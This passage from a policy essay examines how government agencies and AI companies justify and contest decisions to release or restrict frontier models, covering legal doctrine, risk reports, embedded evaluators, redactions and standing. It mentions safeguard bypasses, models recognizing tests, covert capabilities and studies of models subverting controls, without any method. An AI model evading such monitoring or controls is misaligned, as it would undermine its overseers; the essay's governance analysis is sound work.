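The majority tried to limit this risk. A decision can stand even if the official also had political motives or unstated reasons. The officials' reported worry about Chinese access to Claude Mythos, for example, would not by itself have made their concern about Fable 5's safeguards a pretext. A challenger would need strong evidence that the stated concern played no real part. In the census case, that evidence included more than 12,000 pages of internal documents that the government had at first left out of the record.

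### What a statement of reasons for a model should contain

No US law sets out what a statement of reasons for a decision about a model should contain, but these cases suggest most of it. The statement should name the legal power the agency is using and the standard it is applying. "Unacceptable risk" is a vague standard unless the agency also says what kind of harm it means, how likely that harm must be, and what it is comparing the model with. The Fable 5 dispute showed that comparing the model with tools already available is especially important.

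The agency should report test results in enough detail for another expert to judge them, including the number of attempts, the model version, the time and tools testers had, and the uncertainty in the result. It should then describe the safeguards and how they performed, because a decision usually depends on both what the model can do without safeguards and how likely someone is to get past them.

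*State Farm* and *Regents* show why the statement should discuss narrower alternatives, such as limiting one type of request or one group of users. It should also address the strongest evidence against the restriction. For Fable 5, this would have been Anthropic's finding that other companies' models could produce the same demonstration. The agency should also say what would lead it to lift or change the restriction. US courts do not generally require this, but without it a company cannot tell what it needs to fix.

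An agency could use the same list to explain a decision to leave a model on the market, and a company could use it to explain its own releases. System cards already include many of the test results. The idea is not unique to US law, since EU institutions have a general legal duty to give reasons for their decisions.

### A hypothetical example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A statute lets an agency restrict a model that makes serious cyberattacks much easier for people without expert skills. Under its published threshold, the agency will act if a model's success rate on attack tasks, with its safeguards bypassed, is probably at least 10 percentage points higher than that of the best model already on the market.

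Testers give each model 100 tasks, drawn separately at random from a large pool. Model M completes 34 and the best existing model completes 18. The method for bypassing Model M's safeguards works in 60 of 200 attempts. An inadequate statement might read:

> Model M poses an unacceptable risk to national security. In our tests it completed 34% of cyberattack tasks after testers bypassed its safeguards. The company must suspend all access immediately.

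The figure of 34% is accurate, but it is not very informative on its own. Readers cannot tell that an existing model already completes 18% of the tasks, or how many tasks there were. The agency has not explained why it is suspending every use of the model, and the company does not know what it would have to change. A better statement would be longer, though it could still fit on a page:

> Under our power to restrict models that make serious cyberattacks much easier, we are ordering the company to block cybersecurity requests to Model M from unverified users for 30 days. Other uses may continue. Model M completed 34 of 100 attack tasks, against 18 of 100 for the best existing model. The gain is 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 28. The true gain could be below our threshold of 10 points, but we think it is probably above it. The bypass of the model's current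 safeguards worked in 60 of 200 attempts, so they are not reliable. We did not test attacks on live systems. The company's own tests found a gain of only 5 points. We give them less weight because its testers had one hour for each task and ours had eight, and a determined attacker would have more than an hour. We considered suspending the whole model, but found no similar risk in its other uses. We also considered waiting three weeks for more tests, but the bypass is already public. We will lift the order early if the bypass works in no more than 5 of 500 new attempts, or if a test with 400 tasks for each model shows a gain below 10 points.

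The standard error of the difference is the square root of [(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 100) + (0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 100)], or about 6.1 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a confidence interval of about 12 points on either side of the 16-point difference. The agency proposes a larger test because using 400 tasks for each model would halve that margin.

The second order could still be wrong, but the company now knows where to challenge it. It could argue that eight hours is unrealistic, run the larger test itself, or fix the bypass. Another official with the same results might reasonably have waited, because the gain could be as low as 4 points. After *State Farm* and the census case, a court would probably accept either choice if the agency explained it this carefully.

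### Does having to justify a decision improve it?

Giving reasons helps outsiders find mistakes, and it might also help officials avoid them. Psychologists have tested a similar idea, typically by comparing participants who are told they will have to explain their judgments to another person with participants who are not.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on accountability and found that it can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse. It works best when people learn they will be held accountable before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people decided than in what they decided.

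In one experiment from this literature, participants read evidence from a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. They usually gave too much weight to the evidence they read first. Those who knew from the start that they would have to justify their judgment avoided this mistake, but those who found out only after reading the evidence still made it.

Having to justify a decision can also make people defensive. Once they have committed to it, they tend to look for arguments that support it. If they know what their audience wants to hear, they often shift their views towards it without thinking much harder. An official who writes the reasons for a restriction after the secretary has announced it is therefore unlikely to reconsider it, and one who knows which result the White House prefers may simply argue for that result.

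Accountability can lead professionals to conform too. For *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) asked staff from several advertising agencies to take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When they were accountable, they sometimes favoured information that would be acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

A duty to give reasons could require people to justify how they made a decision or how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter, describes experiments in which people did better when they had to answer for how they decided rather than for the outcome, but it also points out blind spots in that research. In a later ten-month forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. All the accountable groups did better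 than the group that answered for neither, but unlike in the earlier experiments, people who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered only for their reasoning.

An agency that decides whether to release or restrict a model often never learns whether it was right. If it restricts the model, nobody can observe the attacks that would otherwise have happened. The agency could still include some predictions it can check in its statement of reasons, such as the result it expects from a larger test, and later compare them with what happens.

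None of these experiments involved regulators deciding whether to restrict an AI model, and results from simulated meetings may not hold in a cabinet department. A chapter on intelligence agencies, published by the US National Academies, warns that accountability "is no panacea" and recommends controlled field trials before agencies adopt new systems. For now, the better argument for requiring reasons is that they let others find errors, rather than that they make officials wiser. Still, the experiments support asking officials to write down their reasons before they announce a decision.

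### Reasons as commitments

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in a 1995 article, *Giving Reasons*, and again in his book *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, that giving a reason creates a commitment, because a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If an agency restricts Model M "because it can find flaws in widely used software", that reason applies to every model that can do the same, so the agency has committed itself, at least provisionally, to restricting those models too. It can still treat a later case differently, but it must then explain how that case differs.

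Anthropic's objection to withdrawing models over narrow flaws relied on the same logic. If officials did not want to restrict every model with such a flaw, the flaw could not have been their only reason. They might also have thought that Fable 5 was more capable than other models, or that Anthropic had responded badly. Stating either reason would have given other companies some idea of how the government would treat them, and would have made it harder for the government to favour one company.

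Schauer recognized a drawback of this commitment, which is that it binds officials in cases they have not seen yet. This is hard when the technology changes every few months. A broad reason may soon look mistaken, and a very narrow one ("because of the report we received on Thursday") gives no guidance for other cases. In the second *Chenery* decision, the Supreme Court accepted that agencies sometimes need to work case by case until they have enough experience to make a general rule. An agency in this position could call its threshold provisional and set a date for reviewing it, but it would still be committed to treating similar models alike until then.

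### Late, defensive and falsely precise reasons

One objection to requiring reasons is that officials sometimes decide first and find reasons later, as the census case showed. The *Chenery* rule does not prevent this, because it only requires officials to give their reasons by the time they act. But they still have to find a reason that fits the evidence, and they cannot replace it if someone shows that it is wrong, so some decisions will fail.

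AI may make this problem worse, because it can write a plausible justification for almost anything in seconds. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, discusses a Nevada plan to cut the time for each unemployment benefits ruling from three hours to five minutes by having an AI system draft it for a human referee to approve. He worries that busy referees will approve the drafts without thinking about them. He prefers the approach of an Australian case in which judges held that a minister had to consider people's submissions himself and could not rely on a summary. US courts focus on the explanation, so they might not notice that nobody had really thought about the decision. An agency could partly address this by having the responsible official sign the statement of reasons and answer questions about it.

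Agencies may also write their reasons for judges rather than for the public. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how the government took three years to change one number in an air pollution standard. It had to process 700,000 comments, and it published a 200-page preamble although the APA requires only a "concise general statement". If an agency wrote 200 pages about each AI model, the model would be out of date before the agency finished.

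But much of that burden comes from the procedure for making general rules, and an order about one model can be far shorter. Under *Regents*, an agency may also elaborate later on the reasons it gave, so a single page on the day of the decision could be enough at first. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a standing file on each AI system they use themselves, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. With a similar file on each frontier model, an agency could refer to earlier tests without describing them again.

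The objection about precision is stronger. The result of a model evaluation depends on the tasks testers choose, the tools they have and how hard they try. Outside tests of Fable 5's safeguards before its release, for instance, gave conflicting results. In the hypothetical example, the confidence interval reflects only chance in which tasks the testers drew. A reader could easily mistake it for the total uncertainty, which includes the possibility that the whole set of tasks is a poor guide to real attacks.

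An agency can reduce this risk by listing what it did not test and saying plainly how much it trusts the result. It should also leave out numbers that have no real basis, such as a 3.7% chance of catastrophe. Sometimes the real reason will be that the tests are inconclusive and the agency would rather make one kind of mistake than the other. A court can accept that reason, and the company and the public can challenge it more easily than a number that hides the same judgment.

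## Reasons and appeals inside AI companies

AI companies publish much of what a good statement of reasons would contain, and usually far more than the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026. Some now let outside evaluators check their claims. But the company chooses the evaluators and has a say in how much of the evidence they can disclose, and nobody outside the company can make it reconsider a release.

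### What companies publish

Companies set thresholds for dangerous abilities in their safety frameworks and report test results in system cards. Anthropic also writes risk reports, in which it argues for an estimate of the risk that remains across its models on a given date.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists ways the argument could fail, for example if models recognize tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

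These reports can contain embarrassing admissions. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that for eleven months it had not run its bioweapons filters on conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders would probably not have found out otherwise.

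However, a company can rewrite the framework it judges itself by. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the third version of the company's framework dropped a commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not show that the risk was acceptable. Calvin also objected that a separate compliance framework contains no binding rules about internal use. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. That may be true, but outsiders can't rely much on a published threshold if the company can change it when a model gets close.

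### One release, from threshold to decision

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One threshold in the company's framework at the time was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have triggered stricter requirements, because such a model might speed up AI development too much for safety work to keep pace.

According to the system card, Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule out its ability to replace a junior researcher. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought that better tools could enable the model to replace a junior researcher within three months. The company concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold and released it with the same level of safeguards as its predecessor.

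A reader can follow each of these steps and see where the argument is weakest. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did this for a risk report from the same month, which also used a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it accepted it because of what people had learned since the release, including from METR's own tests.

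By then it was May, and customers had been using Opus 4.6 for three months. A court reviewing a government agency would have ignored the later evidence under the *Chenery* rule and might well have sent the decision back to the agency. METR could only recommend a better survey. The weak survey did little practical harm here, since the model seems to have been as safe as Anthropic thought, but it could have supported a release that turned out badly.

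### What state laws require

American companies published these documents voluntarily until January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

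New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a similar published framework and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state requires companies to hire an outside auditor. Earlier versions of both bills did, but legislators removed the requirement, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois had approved SB 315 by June 2026. It shares the core of the other two laws but also requires outside audits.

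The state attorney general enforces the law in both California and New York. California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue, though the bad publicity might matter more.

Neither law lets an outsider demand an answer. SB 53 requires developers to give the public a way to contact them, but doesn't require them to reply. Someone who thinks a system card is wrong can complain to the attorney general, who has no obligation to act and could do little about reasoning that is merely poor. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and lets the state punish a company for breaking its own framework, but a company that honestly reports a survey of 16 people has probably done neither.

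### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's August report more closely in the autumn. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

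The reviewers relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not examine the systems it describes. That version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and some of these made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require some redactions. It compared the team to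 the examiners regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that might speed up its competitors' work.

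The public and private versions of the August report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, also differed on this subject. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

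Both descriptions are accurate, but they leave different impressions, which matters because the framework contains an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk in July was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect that the threshold might have been crossed.

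### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

In September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November, the company named four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They have received narrower access than Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

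Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides any request for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. This last restriction is serious because outsiders already learn so little about models that companies keep internal.

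Apollo Research has a larger project, described in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A team of six is working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

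METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work. It is useful, but it does little to make OpenAI answerable to anyone else.

Critics have focused on how little the evaluators can learn from staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a research group called Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that evaluators can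 ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

The limits on Apollo's access may affect its results. By early December, researchers at Nightingale were warning that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It is too early to know whether they are right. An inconclusive report would still be of some use if it explained what Apollo could not examine. But a company could easily present "the evaluators found no problem" as good news when the evaluators had not been able to look for one.

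### Boards and staff

Some people inside a company can challenge a release before it happens. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a model until the company addresses the committee's concerns. Its members are directors of the foundation that controls OpenAI. Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to elect a majority of its directors. Both bodies can put pressure on executives, but customers and members of the public have no right to bring a case to either. Transluce, an evaluator at OpenAI, is a partial exception because it can take disagreements about access or redactions to executives and then to the committee.

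Employees have somewhat stronger rights, at least in California. SB 53 protects staff who work on severe safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report such a danger internally and send them monthly updates on the investigation, which the law does not promise to anyone outside the company.

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", in a dispute that tested how safe staff feel in raising concerns. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

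The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and apply it too harshly to people whose work involves sharing information with evaluators. Deciding whether that happened would require the messages and the policy as staff understood it at the time. OpenAI investigated its own complaint and then imposed the penalty, so an independent review would have been valuable to both sides. If OpenAI was right, the review would have made its answer to the accusation of retaliation more convincing.

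SB 53 probably would not have helped. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. It does not protect reports to outside evaluators, even those the company has invited in. OpenAI's approved list for the November pilots at least lets some employees know that they can speak freely, but everyone else may reasonably conclude that it is safer to say nothing. A better rule would protect any honest disclosure to an evaluator with a duty of confidentiality.

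### Who should settle disputes over redactions

Companies have good reasons to withhold some evidence. A detailed account of how testers bypassed a safeguard could help an attacker, and a description of a training method could help a competitor. METR has often accepted such reasons. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, evaluators read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. When METR reviewed a later version, it assessed the redactions against four criteria.

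But an evaluator cannot overrule the company, and may be reluctant to press its objections. METR depends on AI companies for access, and they can decline to invite it back. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected which redactions it contested.

Evaluators can usually disclose that a redaction affected their conclusions, which stops a company from passing off a censored report as a complete one. However, readers still cannot tell whether the conclusions are right. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Cotra also wants companies to learn the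 details of one another's safety methods.

This conflicts directly with Anthropic's explanation for the November redactions, which is that it does not want to help other developers move faster. Anyone worried about the speed of AI progress might agree with that reason. But a single paragraph could teach a competitor both how to monitor its models and how to train them more quickly. Somebody has to weigh these two effects for each passage, and the company has too much to gain from secrecy to make that decision itself.

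OpenAI's board committee would be a better judge than the executives whose work is under review. It will also receive Transluce's full findings, including what the public does not see. But its members are responsible for the company whose secrets are at stake, and they do not have to explain their rulings to anyone.

SB 53 provides part of an alternative. A developer that redacts a document the law requires must describe the redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full text for five years, so the attorney general could check the redaction later. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) comments on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law and suggests going further. A regulator would hold a confidential unredacted copy, and an adjudicator would settle disputes about what the public may see.

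Khan's approach seems the best of these, provided the adjudicator works quickly and can order less than full publication. In the dispute over Anthropic's research speed, for example, the adjudicator could have told the company to write "roughly two" without making it reveal the underlying data. The adjudicator would also need enough technical knowledge to recognize when a supposed secret is already common practice in the industry.

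### Appeals against online platforms

Online platforms have had to handle very large numbers of appeals against their decisions. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that removes a user's post or suspends an account must tell the user why, stating the facts, the law or rule it applied, whether it used automation, and how to appeal. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform cannot decide the complaint by software alone.

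A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which normally have 90 days to decide. Their decisions do not bind the platform. The platform pays the fees if the user wins, and the user pays little or nothing either way.

The European Commission has counted about 165 million complaints to platforms since 2024, and says the platforms reversed their decision in around 30% of them. The independent bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and ruled against the platform in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, has decided many cases in the user's favour by default because the platform did not send it the disputed content, and an independent reviewer has few other options when it has no power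 to obtain the record.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also has an Oversight Board, which it created in 2020 and funds through a separate trust. The Board chooses a few difficult and important cases from the appeals it receives, and Meta has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts. By the end of 2021, the Board had received more than 1.1 million appeals and published 20 decisions, 14 of which overturned Meta. Since these cases were not typical, the share overturned doesn't show how often Meta is wrong overall. Before the Board ruled, Meta decided that it had made a mistake in 51 of the 130 shortlisted cases, so the prospect of review alone had some effect.

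The Board normally has 90 days to decide, but it can speed up urgent cases. In December 2023 it ruled on two posts about the Israel–Hamas war within 12 days.

Meta follows the Board's binding decisions but is more selective about its wider recommendations, which Meta only has to respond to. In 2023 the Board ruled that Meta should remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta took down the video but left the accounts up.

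### From a post to a model

The platform rules would suit AI companies' decisions about individual customers fairly well. Anthropic, for instance, decides who can use Claude Mythos 5, and its classifiers have blocked legitimate questions from biologists. Like a platform, it could give a rejected applicant a short reason, have a different employee review the case, and let the applicant go to an outside body if they still disagreed. The reasons would have to be less specific than the platforms' when detail would help someone evade the safeguards. But a reason such as "we could not confirm your laboratory's address" reveals very little, and the applicant can act on it.

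Article 20 also lets people complain when a platform leaves up a post they reported, not just when it removes their own. An equivalent rule for frontier models would give researchers the right to report a dangerous flaw and appeal if the company did nothing. This would partly correct the imbalance in US administrative law between challenges to restrictions and challenges to releases.

A decision to release a model to everyone is much harder to fit into this kind of system, because a company cannot reverse it for one worried person the way a platform can restore one person's post without affecting anyone else's. Millions of separate complaints about the same release would also be pointless, since they would all depend on the same evidence. It would make more sense to hold one proceeding in which a few representatives of users, security experts and people at risk make their arguments.

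The Oversight Board came closest to this in its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's accounts. It upheld Facebook's (now Meta's) decision to suspend them after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that the company had set no time limit and no criteria for lifting the suspension. It gave the company six months to reconsider. Facebook then set a two-year suspension and published rules for similar cases. A reviewer could likewise respond to a poorly explained release or restriction by telling the company to apply a clear standard, without choosing the outcome for it.

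Speed and reversibility are bigger problems. Restoring a post repairs most of the harm from removing it, but withdrawing a model does not undo the cyberattacks people have already carried out with it. Ninety days is also more than half the time between the releases of Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. For the most serious objections, the review would have to come before the release, or the reviewer would need the power to suspend access to particular functions while considering the case.

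A company that releases a few frontier models a year cannot learn much from the percentage of its decisions that a reviewer overturns, and would have to study each case in detail. A platform with 165 million complaints can use that percentage to find out which rules produce the most mistakes.

A private appeal body can also review only the decisions that the company lets it review. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its hate speech rules and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States without first putting the changes to the Oversight Board. The Board later criticized Meta for announcing them hastily, but could not reverse them. The general release of a model is more like a policy change than the removal of a post, so a company might prefer to keep that decision for itself. The reviewer's power over releases would therefore have to come from a law or contract that the company could not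 easily change.

The reviewer would also need much better access to evidence than the Oversight Board normally needs. Board members can read a disputed post and the rule it supposedly broke. To review the release of Opus 4.6, they would have needed the survey answers, the test results and permission to test the model themselves. METR's team at Anthropic may now have such access, but it has no power to delay a release.

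## Who can bring a challenge, and which decisions can be challenged

AI companies offer outsiders no real appeal against a release, so anyone who objects to one usually has to challenge a government decision in court. A federal court will hear the case only if the objector has standing and the decision is one that courts can review. Both rules make it easier to challenge a restriction than a release. In 2026 the US government also handled most releases through requests and agreements, which courts may not be able to review.

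### Two cases about standing

To have standing, a person must show that they face a present or imminent injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling would probably remedy it. Two recent Supreme Court cases, both against the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), show that standing is much easier to establish for people who want a product on the market than for people who want it more tightly controlled.

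In *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that retailers can challenge the FDA's refusal to authorize a manufacturer's e-cigarettes. The tobacco statute lets "any person adversely affected" by a refusal ask a court to review it. R.J. Reynolds sued together with a Texas retailer and an association of Mississippi retailers. The FDA argued that only the manufacturer could sue, because only the manufacturer had applied. The Court disagreed, because the refusal cost the retailers the profit from selling the product and they risked prosecution if they sold it anyway. The Court was interpreting the tobacco statute, not the constitutional rule about standing. But the APA uses almost the same words as the statute, and lost sales are the plainest kind of injury under either test.

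*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) concerned the FDA's decisions in 2016 and 2021 to loosen its rules for mifepristone, a drug used in abortions. The agency eventually stopped requiring patients to collect the drug in person. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion sued. The doctors did not prescribe mifepristone, and the FDA had not ordered them to do anything, but they expected to have to treat patients with complications, which would violate their consciences and take them away from their other patients.

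The Court unanimously held that the doctors and associations had no standing. Federal law already let doctors refuse to take part in abortions, and the link between looser rules and a cost to any particular doctor was too speculative. If the doctors could sue, the Court reasoned, firefighters could sue over looser building codes. The associations had also spent money opposing the FDA's decisions, but the Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". The Court accepted that perhaps nobody could challenge the new rules in court, and that opponents might have to take their case to politicians and voters.

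A developer's business customers are in much the same position as the retailers if an agency blocks a frontier model. A hospital security manager who expects an approved model to lead to more cyberattacks is in the position of the doctors.

### The possible challengers

The table shows who would probably have standing in federal court if an agency blocked or approved a model under an ordinary statute.

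| Challenger | The agency blocks the model | The agency approves the model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Only against conditions it dislikes |
| Customers | Probably, if they lose business or cannot buy the model | Rarely |
| Rivals | Rarely | Possibly, if they lose sales |
| People exposed to the risk | Only if they also wanted to use the model | Rarely, until someone is hurt |
| States | Possibly, as customers | Possibly, if the state itself bears a cost |
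| Campaign groups | Through a member who could sue | Through a member who could sue |

A developer can easily show injury from an order blocking its model, but it may not want to sue. It will need cooperation from the same officials for its next model, and a lawsuit might last longer than the model's commercial life.

Customers have less to lose by suing, as Legion LegalTech did over Claude Fable 5. A company that builds products on a model can point to lost sales, as the retailers did. Someone who only wanted to use the model may also be able to sue. In 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington let consumer groups challenge fuel economy rules because their members could not buy the larger cars they wanted. Customers would also have to show that the developer would bring the model back if they won, which is easy when the developer has publicly objected to the order.

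Rivals could in principle challenge an approval. In 1970 the Supreme Court let companies that sold data processing services contest an official ruling that allowed banks to sell them too. However, a challenger's interests must also arguably be among those the statute protects, and lost sales might not count under a law about public safety. It would be odd if a competitor losing sales could get a hearing more easily than a hospital worried about cyberattacks, though the competitor would have the technical knowledge to argue the case well.

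Courts have sometimes let states bring challenges that individuals would have struggled to bring. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because rising seas were already taking land the state owned. A state could make a similar argument if criminals had used a model to attack its computer systems. But in 2023 the Court ruled that Texas and Louisiana could not sue over their complaint that federal officials were arresting too few immigrants, which they said cost them money.

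States have more freedom to sue a company under their own laws. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a suit in which Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. That case is about harm to children, but a state could use the same kind of law against misleading claims about a frontier model's safeguards.

Campaign groups can sue in federal court on behalf of a member who could have sued alone. They may find it easier to sue in state courts, which do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to freeze development of the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's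 Unfair Competition Law, and no court had ruled when the article appeared the next day.

Private plaintiffs under that law must have lost money or property. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that a medical association met this requirement when its staff spent time responding to an insurer's policy. A year later, the US Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in the mifepristone case. Under the California ruling, the nonprofits may have standing, but they would still have to prove that the companies are breaking the law, which is likely to be much harder.

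### Why a small chance of a large harm is hard to plead

The people a released model could harm have the most at stake but usually the weakest claim to standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued because they feared that the government would intercept their calls. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because a future injury must be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on a chain of guesses about what other people would do. The Court has also accepted a "substantial risk" of harm in some cases.

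A challenge to a release would require a chain of events such as someone getting past the safeguards, using the model in an attack that would otherwise have failed, and harming the person who sues.

Courts have occasionally allowed a group to sue over a small risk spread over many people. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington considered a rule that allowed continued use of a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An expert estimated that the rule gave each person a lifetime risk of skin cancer of about 1 in 200,000. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which brought the case, had nearly half a million members, so it could expect two to four of them to get cancer because of the rule. The court held that this was enough for the group to sue.

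The same arithmetic works less well for a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a cyberattack that seriously harms a million Americans. If about 340 million people are equally exposed, each person's risk is about 1 in 340,000. A group with half a million members could expect about 1.5 of them to be harmed, which is close to the figure in the pesticide case. But because all the members face the same event, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them is harmed and a 0.1% chance that nearly 1,500 are. The group therefore cannot say that some of its members will almost certainly be harmed.

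The law has also become stricter since 2006. The Washington court soon began to require a substantial probability of harm as well as a substantial increase in risk. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that an organization could sue because some of its hundreds of thousands of members were statistically bound to be affected. It required the organization to name a member with a specific injury.

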